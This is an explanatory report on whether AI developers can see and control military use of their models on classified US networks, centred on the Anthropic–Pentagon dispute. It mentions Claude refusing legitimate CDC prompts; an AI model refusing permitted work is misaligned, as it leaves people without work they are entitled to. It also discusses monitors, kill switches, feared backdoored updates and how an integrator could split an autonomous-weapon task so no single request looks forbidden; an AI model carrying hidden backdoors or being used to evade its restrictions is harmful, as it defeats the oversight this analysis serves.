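# Can AI developers oversee military use of their models? Staff supervision and acceptable use policies in classified settings

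## What does it mean to oversee a military AI system, and who is involved?

Overseeing a military AI system means being able to see how armed forces use it, judge whether the rules allow a particular use, and stop or correct that use. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) has run commercial large language models on secret networks since late 2024. These models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text, and newer ones also interpret images and operate other software. Private companies built them for the general market, and some of these companies try to limit what an army may do with their product. Whether a company can enforce a limit inside a secret network depends on who controls each part of the system and who is allowed to see it.

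A developer sets out its limits in an acceptable use policy (AUP), or usage policy, a written list of what customers may and may not do with the model. A contract binds the customer to this policy. OpenAI's published principles of July 2026, for example, rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" in its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pentagon officials consider such company rules unnecessary. They believe the military should be free to use a commercial tool in any way that complies with US law, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. This dispute is about who may add rules beyond the law, and it would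 exist even if the developer could see everything the military did with its model.

### The parties between a model and a soldier

A soldier who uses a commercial model seldom deals with the company that trained it. The first secret-level deployment of Claude shows which companies can stand between them. In November 2024 Anthropic, Claude's developer, and Palantir, a contractor that makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced a partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Anthropic and Palantir, Claude ran inside Palantir's AI Platform, in an environment that Palantir hosted with AWS's support and that the Pentagon had accredited for secret data.

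Anthropic, the developer, controlled the model. A developer decides how to train its model, which requests the model should refuse, which version to hand over and what the AUP forbids. AWS, the cloud provider, controlled the data centres and machines, which a provider can run without knowing what any request is for. Palantir was the integrator, the contractor that builds a model into a larger system and supplies that system to the government. An integrator has considerable influence in practice because its software selects the data that go to the model, adds standing instructions and displays the answer.

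The government operator is the agency or command that runs the finished system. AWS uses the Pentagon's term "mission owner" for this party and describes a two-step approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, authorises the cloud service, and the mission owner then assesses and authorises its own system on top of it. The operator also hands out accounts and sets tasks. The end user, such as an intelligence analyst, planner or soldier, writes the request and decides what to do with the answer.

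Some companies have more than one of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and sells cloud services. The chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection publish open models, which others can copy and build on, so the developer of such a model may no longer be involved once it is released.

### Classification, Impact Levels and air gaps

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. To read any of it, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government finding that they may receive classified information. They also need a "need to know", which means that an assigned task requires that particular information.

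The Pentagon has a separate scale for cloud computing, called Impact Levels (IL), which rates a computing environment by the sensitivity of the information it may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* defines four levels, and the January 2025 edition (DoD, 2025) keeps them. Officials and journalists also refer to an IL7.

| Level | What the environment may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs little protection, such as public websites |
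| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but carries restrictions on handling |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
| IL7 | Not in the guide; a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems |

Sources disagree about the last row. When DISA first released the guide, it excluded missions classified above secret and left them to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) uses IL7 for the most highly classified systems, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) links it to "highly restricted data". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) puts both IL6 and IL7 at secret or below. This is probably a mistake, because it would make IL7 redundant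 with IL6.

IL6 data is physically separated as well as labeled. STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024) reproduces a DISA rule that this data must stay in dedicated cloud infrastructure, inside facilities approved for classified processing. The networks are separate too. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* distinguishes NIPRNet, which is unclassified and connected to the internet, from SIPRNet, which carries classified information, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, so nothing passes between them and the public internet without an approved transfer. Ordinary business customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents, but on an air-gapped network someone has to bring in a copy of the model,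 and the requests stay inside.

Even a plain record of requests and answers can be sensitive. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, describes a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each suitably protected. A user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system combines the sources into an assessment of weak points that no single document contained. A log of such answers could need more protection than the source files. Classification is also uneven. In a notice summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to the outdated programs that hundreds of classifying officials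 rely on.

### How commercial models reached classified networks

Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Claude joined Palantir's platform in late 2024 and was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which gives little indication of what the Pentagon actually spent. The stated purpose was "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The CDAO also mentioned models inside existing military platforms, including the Maven Smart System. Palantir operates Maven, the Pentagon's main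 platform for organising intelligence, so an analyst could work with a developer's model every day without opening the developer's own products.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. By February 2026 it wanted models at every classification level, as its technology chief, Emil Michael, told executives at a White House meeting. Sources told Reuters that it also wanted them without the usual usage restrictions. OpenAI had just joined GenAI.mil on terms that lifted many of its normal limits but kept some safeguards, and Google and xAI had similar deals. The Decoder noted that Claude was then the only model available on classified networks, and only through third parties. In early March OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified environments and promised that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved.

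On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". It named SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS, and added Oracle within hours. The list did not include Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The eight agreements were not all new. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the department did not give start dates or dollar amounts. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement on the list was the same one it had made in March, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax. It was unclear from the report whether the announcement changed much for Amazon and Microsoft, which had long worked with the military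 in classified settings.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing. Both additions are for unclassified work. No further agreement for classified networks seems to have followed by early December 2026. Anthropic's 27 October deal with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, extends to sensitive but unclassified work (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

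It is hard to establish which model Maven was running in the meantime. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", as had about 90% of classified work overall. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, and they described it as part of Maven, according to a report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A week later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced", as reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). *Palantir affirme que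 le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the successors. If the department's own technology chief and people close to the work disagree about which model is in use, an outsider is unlikely to learn what it is used for.

### What the models do

Much of the reported use is office work. The Army built a chatbot that helps recruiters find out which waiver an applicant needs. A Pentagon task force built one tool that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and another that cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk reported these figures, which come from the builders themselves. The War Department counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil in the portal's first five months, along with "hundreds of thousands of agents". But an official told Vincent in September,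 "I can't build agents", and said he or she got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems.

Work on classified networks is closer to combat. In 2024, Anthropic and Palantir described processing large volumes of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* cites BBC sources who described analysts going through satellite images and drone footage on Maven. The sources said the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. They also said the military used Claude in its operations against Iran. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude through Palantir in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

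### Seeing, judging and acting

"Human oversight" of military AI usually means that a person is in charge of the system, which is narrower than the oversight this report examines. One company's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, a person familiar with the agreement told the Associated Press. The person in charge under such a clause may well be an officer. Oversight by a developer would let someone outside the chain of command check how that officer uses the system.

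Seeing, in this sense, means having access to the requests and the answers, and to enough context to know what an answer was for. Judging requires a rule and somebody competent to apply it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance of Americans means. Rules on weapons can be similarly hard to apply. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human to approve. He said they fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, yet automate the choice of targets. Acting means blocking a request, suspending an account, switching the system off, or alerting somebody who has to respond.

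The government operator, whose conduct an acceptable use policy is supposed to limit, comes closest to holding all three powers. It can keep the logs, it employs the lawyers and it controls the accounts.

An engineer whom a developer sends to a base to fix its software is doing support work, not oversight, whatever clearance he holds. His job is to make the software run, and nobody has asked him to decide whether a mission complies with the AUP. He can restart or change the program, but being able to break it does not give him the authority to stop its use. He sees error messages and perhaps some of the screens, and people who work this closely with a unit can learn a lot about its tasks. The Pentagon's task force, for example, built its cyber tool in a tent at Fort Campbell, next to the soldiers who needed it.

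An analyst who reads usage logs can notice some forbidden uses, even if she has no power to stop them. She can see that somebody asked for a summary of the vehicles in a set of images, but the log may not show whether an officer then used the summary for a supply estimate or a strike list, so she can only partly judge the use. The value of her work depends on who receives her reports. If the recipient has the power to suspend the use and a duty to answer her, the two of them together may provide something close to oversight. If the reports are only filed, they provide a record of use but no oversight.

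A company that can end its contract but sees no logs does not know when to use that power. Anthropic seems to have been near this position after the Maduro raid. One of its executives asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that it was meant as disapproval of any operation. Ending a contract also removes permitted uses, such as the recruiting chatbot, along with the forbidden one, and a model deep inside another system takes time to remove. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon set a six-month deadline for phasing out Anthropic's products, but it did not announce the end of their use until 5 October, more than seven months later. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown, told the BBC that the delay indicates such tools are "not just plug and play". A developer that withdrew its model over a single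 forbidden use might face a similar wait, and the use could continue in the meantime.

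## What can a developer see or change once its model runs on a classified network?

While the US military was using Claude on classified networks, Anthropic could not read the requests, block them or switch the model off. Judge Rita Lin treated these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The August ruling came in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk, a government finding that a supplier could endanger national security systems. Most of the technical detail comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in making his employer look harmless, but the government did not rebut his account, and its own lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing. He described only Anthropic's models, and other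 developers' arrangements could differ.

### One request on two systems

An analyst might give Claude a list of several hundred names and phone numbers and ask which of these people know each other. This may be ordinary intelligence work if they are foreign soldiers, but a request with the same wording could be part of the mass domestic surveillance that Anthropic forbids if they are Americans who went to the same protest.

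On Anthropic's commercial service, the company's systems hold the names, the question and the answer at least until they have produced the answer. How long they keep a copy afterwards presumably depends on the contract and the company's rules.

The model may decline the request, because Anthropic trains it to avoid certain tasks. The California court counted this training as the first of three layers of protection on commercial Claude. The second is a set of safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Such safeguards are often classifiers, which score a request or an answer for signs of forbidden use. At this point Anthropic holds the data and can stop the exchange without asking anyone.

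The court did not describe what happens after an alert, so the next steps are inferred from Anthropic's control of the service. An employee could read the exchange, check the account's other requests, and write to ask the customer who is on the list. The customer might lie, but if the employee was not satisfied, Anthropic could suspend the account, and the analyst's next request would fail. The usage policy, which the court counted as the third layer, gives Anthropic the contractual grounds to do this.

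On a classified network, the analyst would use Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the models' uses.

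The analyst types the same question into a partner's software, which passes it to a copy of the model inside the secure environment. The names, the question and the answer stay there, held by the government and its contractors. Ramasamy swore that Anthropic could not view these prompts. The court did not record which of the other parties kept the log, or for how long.

Claude Gov might still refuse the request, since Anthropic trained that model too. The analyst would see the refusal, but nobody at Anthropic would. The analyst could then rephrase the request or complain to the integrator.

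Claude Gov also has a monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The California court found that Anthropic could not read these scores and that the monitor could not intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The court did not name anyone who reads the scores. If the government or the integrator does, they have better information about compliance with Anthropic's policy than Anthropic has. A score would not settle the analyst's case, because it does not show whether the people on the list are Americans.

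The government and its contractors also control human review and account suspension. Anthropic could do neither, even though the Pentagon's security agency had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects but did not oblige anyone to show the company what the analysts were typing.

The remaining control was the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit" in the Pentagon's case. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Whether the analyst's request broke this policy would depend on whose names were on the list, and Anthropic had no technical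 means of finding out.

The court found that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility" into the Pentagon's use of its models, which does not rule out second-hand knowledge. The company answered feedback and requests from the Pentagon, and it could ask its partners questions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited an executive's question about one operation, apparently the inquiry to Palantir after the Maduro raid, as one of his reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat. He did not identify any step the company had taken to stop the operation. A developer in this position learns what its customers and partners choose to share, and they may hold its questions against it.

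### The dispute over a kill switch

The Pentagon at first described Anthropic as having far more control. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the model could contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways around a system's normal controls, and that it could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says*, government lawyers told the court that Anthropic might interfere if it felt its red lines were being crossed. Michael went further in a declaration of 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

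If Michael had been right, Anthropic could have enforced its policy by cutting off a command that broke it. But Anthropic would first have needed to learn about the breach, and the memo did not explain how it would detect one or cut off a command.

Within days, Ramasamy wrote in reply that Anthropic had never been able to stop Claude from working, alter it or shut off access, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). This is because Anthropic gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, and the California court found that the company's role in deployment ends there. The copy consists mainly of the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. These stay fixed, so the model does not learn from the analyst's requests or degrade with use, and the drift that Michael described could not occur unless someone installed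 a new version.

To change Claude on a classified network, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely, because it cannot patch Claude the way a company patches ordinary software. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then run security tests and evaluate the new model before anyone may use it in operations. The testers write prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's responses with established baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. It can offer a new version, but it needs approval from the people who control the system to install it.

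The company repeated its denial in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, Newsday reported. It argued that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

By then the Pentagon was already narrowing its argument. In a second declaration, dated 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and wrote only about the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later said that real-time access after deployment was not the department's "true concern", and that they worried instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation, even in outline, of how a backdoor would work. She also recorded a concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

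*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes the July hearing at which the two sides argued about this change. Anthropic's lawyer, Mongan, said the government had turned to the risk before deployment only after the company showed that it had no control afterwards. He called this strong evidence that the security argument was a pretext. Lin agreed that the justification had shifted. But the March filing had already mentioned changes to the model before an operation, and Michael's memo had mentioned hidden biases, so the worry about updates was not entirely new. These concerns do not depend on a kill switch and are harder to answer.

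Michael had also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have relied on the Pentagon to call, and Anthropic could not have seen when an officer went ahead without calling.

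### Influence through training and updates

A developer has most of its influence before it hands over the model. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of general principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. It upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law from the one in the California case, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

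This finding is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy technologically. A trained restriction needs no action by Anthropic after delivery, but it can fail, and the company can no longer observe or adjust the delivered copy.

Trained restrictions can also block legitimate users whose requests look dangerous. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. At the July hearing, a government lawyer still cited the case as an example of what the Pentagon feared, that a guardrail would block a permitted task when lives depended on it. The example is weaker than he suggested,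 because the CDC was not using Claude Gov.

Anthropic's two red lines are harder to train into a model than a ban on weapon recipes, because a request for help with a nerve agent usually contains evidence that it is dangerous, while the analyst's list of names may not. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse every request to map a social network, it would block the foreign intelligence work that its own policy permits. If it trained Claude to refuse only when the people are Americans, an analyst could leave out their nationality, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone.

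Autonomous weapons pose a similar problem. The D.C. Circuit described a system in which Claude would identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon. An integrator could split this work among several programs. Claude might receive a picture and a request to name the vehicle in it, while other software used the answer to decide whether to fire. No one could tell from a single request that it came from an autonomous weapon. Neither court described such a design, but an integrator has enough control over the data Claude receives and the answers it gives to build one.

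The government is concerned about training because it cannot fully check what it receives. Parloff reported that James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer at the July hearing, compared Claude with a rifle. A buyer can take a rifle apart and check it against the specifications, but the Pentagon cannot do this with a large AI model, so Harlow argued that each update was a new opportunity to slip in an undisclosed guardrail. Two of the appeal judges had expressed similar doubts in May. Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

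Harlow was right that restrictions built into a model are hard to find. An engineer cannot open the weights and find a line that forbids a certain task, because the model's behaviour depends on enormous numbers of values together. The Pentagon's testers have to infer the rules from the model's responses to the prompts they think to try, so they could miss a restriction that takes effect only in an unusual situation.

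This was not a reason to single out Anthropic, however. Lin asked Harlow whether a new shipment of drones might also contain hidden software. She later wrote that many suppliers of military computer systems could try to sneak unwanted functions into an update. Harlow's argument also applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic, which also train their models before the Pentagon sees them.

This lack of visibility also makes it harder for a developer to ensure that its restrictions hold. The California court noted that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision. Anthropic can test Claude before delivery, but it will not see if a restriction fails during a real mission, and it may train the next version without knowing about the failure.

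Using training to enforce a disputed policy also carries a legal risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court held that building restrictions into Claude amounted to "manipulating" it under the law in that case, regardless of Anthropic's motives. The article argues that the same reasoning could apply to an ordinary supplier that pushes software updates or cuts off a customer who does not pay, though that goes beyond the facts the court had to decide. Still, a developer that openly trains its red lines into a military model now has reason to fear the same designation a saboteur would receive.

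A developer can also withhold its next model. Harlow told the court that the department needed access to the latest AI models, so withholding them would matter. But the installed version would keep working, and the department could continue the forbidden use with it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers.

### Who would hold the controls in other arrangements

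A model can run in an integrator's cloud, as Claude Gov does, or in a classified cloud that the developer runs itself. An edge device, such as a drone or a vehicle, can also carry its own copy of the model. If the model is open, meaning its weights are public, the government can download it and run its own copy.

In the table, entries marked "documented" are the California court's findings about Claude Gov. Entries marked "inferred" are based on who would normally control the machines, and a contract could change them.

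| Arrangement | Who holds the weights? | Who holds the logs? | Who can update the model? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cloud run by the developer | The developer, on machines the government has approved (inferred) | The developer, as far as the government allows, and the government (inferred) | The developer, with government approval (inferred) | The developer and the government (inferred) |
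| Cloud run by an integrator, as with Claude Gov | The government or a contractor receives a copy (documented); the cloud provider may store it (inferred) | Not the developer (documented); the government or the integrator (inferred) | The developer trains a new version; the Pentagon and the cloud provider test it before approval (documented) | Not the developer (documented); the government or the integrator (inferred) |
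| Edge device | The military unit, on the device (inferred) | The unit, if the device keeps any logs (inferred) | The device's maintainers, with government approval (inferred) | The unit (inferred) |
| Open weights in government hands | The government and anyone else with a copy (inferred) | The government (inferred) | The government, which can retrain its own copy (inferred) | The government (inferred) |

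A developer that ran the classified cloud itself would have the best chance of seeing a forbidden use and stopping it. OpenAI claims it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models, which would require an arrangement closer to this one than to Claude Gov's. Even then, the government could encrypt the logs or decide that the developer's staff had no need to know what they contained. It would also have a reason to prohibit a working off switch by contract, because that is the power Michael accused Anthropic of having.

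In an integrator's cloud, the integrator may be able to do much of what the developer cannot. Palantir, for instance, might be able to read the logs on its platform or suspend a user. A developer could try to negotiate a contract requiring the integrator to send it summaries of the risk scores or investigate the highest ones. But the integrator's customer is the government. Harlow said at the July hearing that when Anthropic asked a contractor about an operation, the question troubled the contractor too, which suggests that the contractor did not see itself as Anthropic's inspector.

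An edge device may have no network connection while in use, so even the government might not see a request until the device came back. The developer could supply a model that stopped working on a fixed date unless someone renewed it. This would limit how long a unit could use the model against the developer's wishes, but it would also stop permitted uses, possibly mid-mission, so the Pentagon would have good reason to refuse it.

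Open weights would take away most of the influence Anthropic kept through training. Government engineers could retrain their copy to remove refusals they disliked without telling the developer. They could also keep an old version for as long as they wanted. Harlow's worry would partly remain, because a company would still have trained the original model, and the engineers could deliberately remove only the restrictions they had found.

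## What would developer staff need in order to supervise use?

Even if the Pentagon gave a developer the logs from a classified network, the developer's staff would still need permission to read them. A reviewer checking requests such as the analyst's list of names and phone numbers would need a clearance for her company, another for herself, a need to know, a secure place to work and access to the logs before she could see the list. She would also need to know enough about the mission to judge the request. If she objected, she would need a contractual right to pause the use and enough independence from the company's sales staff to exercise it. The government decides most of these things, and OpenAI's promise to involve cleared staff covers only the reviewer's own clearance.

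### Clearances for the company and the reviewer

The US government must find the company itself eligible before any employee may see classified information, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for this facility clearance, since the company cannot apply itself. The company must also need the access for a legitimate government purpose. The government checks whether foreign owners or lenders could influence the company. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold personal clearances.

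The vetting can be slow, and Anthropic's took 18 months. A developer that supplied its model through an integrator and only then applied for vetting might wait more than a year before any of its employees could see how the military used the model.

Anthropic's case showed that a facility clearance does not give a company the right to see any particular document. The government, as the customer, can also end the clearance once the company no longer needs access, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A developer that lost its contracts in a dispute over forbidden use could therefore lose the means to investigate that use.

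The reviewer also needs a personnel clearance. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance 197 days. The Top Secret average included 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision.

A chart in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives shorter official times for the whole process, 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, partly because it covers only the fastest 90% of cases across the government. A developer with only a few reviewers cannot assume that all of them will be in that group, so the longer averages are the safer guide. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June, according to the Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics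 (FY26 Q3)* (2026).

A quicker route is temporary eligibility, which the government can grant, normally for up to a year, to an applicant with no adverse information on file. A developer can also save time by hiring somebody who already holds a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council found that War Department officials took about two days to approve the move of an already vetted worker. Many people with clearances presumably come from the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Their experience would help them understand the requests, but they might also be checking the work of former colleagues.

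Citizenship further limits which staff the developer can choose. Under the eCFR's rules on contractors' employees, a foreign citizen can receive only a limited authorisation, in rare cases where the contract urgently needs an unusual skill and no suitable US citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. If the developer's best expert on the model's failures were a Canadian citizen, she could not read the analyst's list, because it is intelligence information.

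Under the same rules, contractors must request only the clearances their work requires and must not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer therefore cannot clear 50 extra people in case it needs more reviewers later.

### Need to know

A cleared employee may see a piece of classified information only if she has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need to know. Under the eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, she has a need to know when someone who already holds the information decides that she requires it for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program".

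Under this definition, an engineer who repairs the software has an essential task, but a reviewer who checks whether an analyst has complied with the developer's usage policy probably does not, unless the contract includes that work. A developer that wants supervision would therefore have to negotiate for review as a contracted service. Otherwise the official who holds the list could properly refuse to show it, even to somebody with a Top Secret clearance.

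Review also conflicts with how intelligence agencies restrict access to secrets. For example, Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, said that an Iraq analyst has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). A reviewer who read every analyst's requests would bypass the limits placed on the analysts themselves. If material leaked from her account or a foreign spy gained access to it, the damage could extend to many programmes, so a cautious security officer would have good reason to limit her to one.

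Limiting each reviewer to one office's requests would hide some forbidden uses. One office might ask Claude to compile a list of protesters, and another might ask for the home addresses of people on a list it had received. A reviewer who saw only the second request might take it for routine record-keeping.

A special access programme restricts information more strictly than its classification level normally requires, and only a senior official with delegated authority can create one. Sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods, has its own control system. A Top Secret clearance is not enough for access to either, because the authority responsible for each category decides who gets access, person by person. A developer may not know that a particular programme exists, so it may not be able to tell what share of its model's use the reviewer sees.

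### A secure workplace and a usable log

The reviewer would have to work at a site approved for classified material. A company needs separate approval to keep such material, and a room that holds more of it than its safes can protect must meet further requirements. Where the room needs an alarm, the eCFR requires Secret-cleared staff to monitor it, under the continuous supervision of a US citizen with access to Secret information. The room would also need a terminal on the right network, connected with the network owner's approval. A developer could avoid this expense by sending its reviewer to a government or Palantir site, but her hosts would control when she could work and which screens she could use.

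Even in a secure room, staff could not review past use without a log, and some systems may not keep one. According to German, secure AI systems are often set to erase questions and answers when a session ends. This protects secrets but also destroys the evidence a reviewer would need. As described earlier, Anthropic cannot see even the risk scores on Claude Gov.

Even a complete record of questions and answers could omit the information supervisors most need. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a secure library for relevant documents and passes extracts to the model with the question. An analyst might type only "summarise the links between these people", while the extracts would contain the people's names, the source of their phone numbers and the reason for collecting them. A useful log would have to include these extracts, the user's unit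 and any action that other software took based on the answer. Each addition would make it harder for developer staff to establish a need to know for the whole log.

### Judging a request and stopping it

Even with the full log, the reviewer still has to decide whether the people on the list are Americans. Under the industrial security rules, "U.S. persons" include citizens, most companies incorporated in the United States, and foreigners whom the intelligence agency concerned knows to be permanent residents. If the developer's policy used a similar definition, the answer would depend partly on what the agency knew about each person. The reviewer would have to ask the agency she was checking and could seldom verify its reply.

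The reviewer could not rely on the analyst's good intentions either. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic warned the Pentagon that using Claude for surveillance could lead to "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The reviewer would need to compare the answer with the original purpose and find out what legal authority the analyst's office had for the collection. She would probably have to spend months close to the unit to learn this, and she might come to share its view of what was necessary. Even if she understood the mission perfectly, she would have no power to stop it.

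The power to pause use has to come from the contract. The clause would have to specify whether the reviewer may block one request, one account or the whole model, how soon the block takes effect, and whether an officer can override it. Without such a clause, the reviewer can only record an objection. The Pentagon has been hostile to giving suppliers this power. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed.

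Hegseth's objection has some basis in American law. Procurement rules reserve "inherently governmental functions" for government personnel because they are too closely tied to the public interest to hand to a company. Commanding troops and directing intelligence operations are standard examples. Unlike a commander, who answers to elected leaders and military law, a contractor answers to its owners and is bound mainly by its contract, and voters cannot remove it. Contractors may therefore collect facts, draft options and warn an officer that a planned use seems forbidden, but they may not decide whom to attack or whether a mission goes ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly accepted this principle in February, when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

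A right to pause is close to this boundary. A company that stops supplying its product under an agreed clause is making a business decision, as contractors routinely do. But if a unit depends on the model during a raid, the reviewer's pause could decide the raid's outcome. One possible compromise would let her hold a request for a short period while a named government official, outside the unit, decides whether it may continue. In urgent operations, the request could proceed and the official could examine it afterwards. Somebody would have to answer her advice, but the government would keep the final decision. This is weaker than a veto, but it would leave a record of who approved the use and why.

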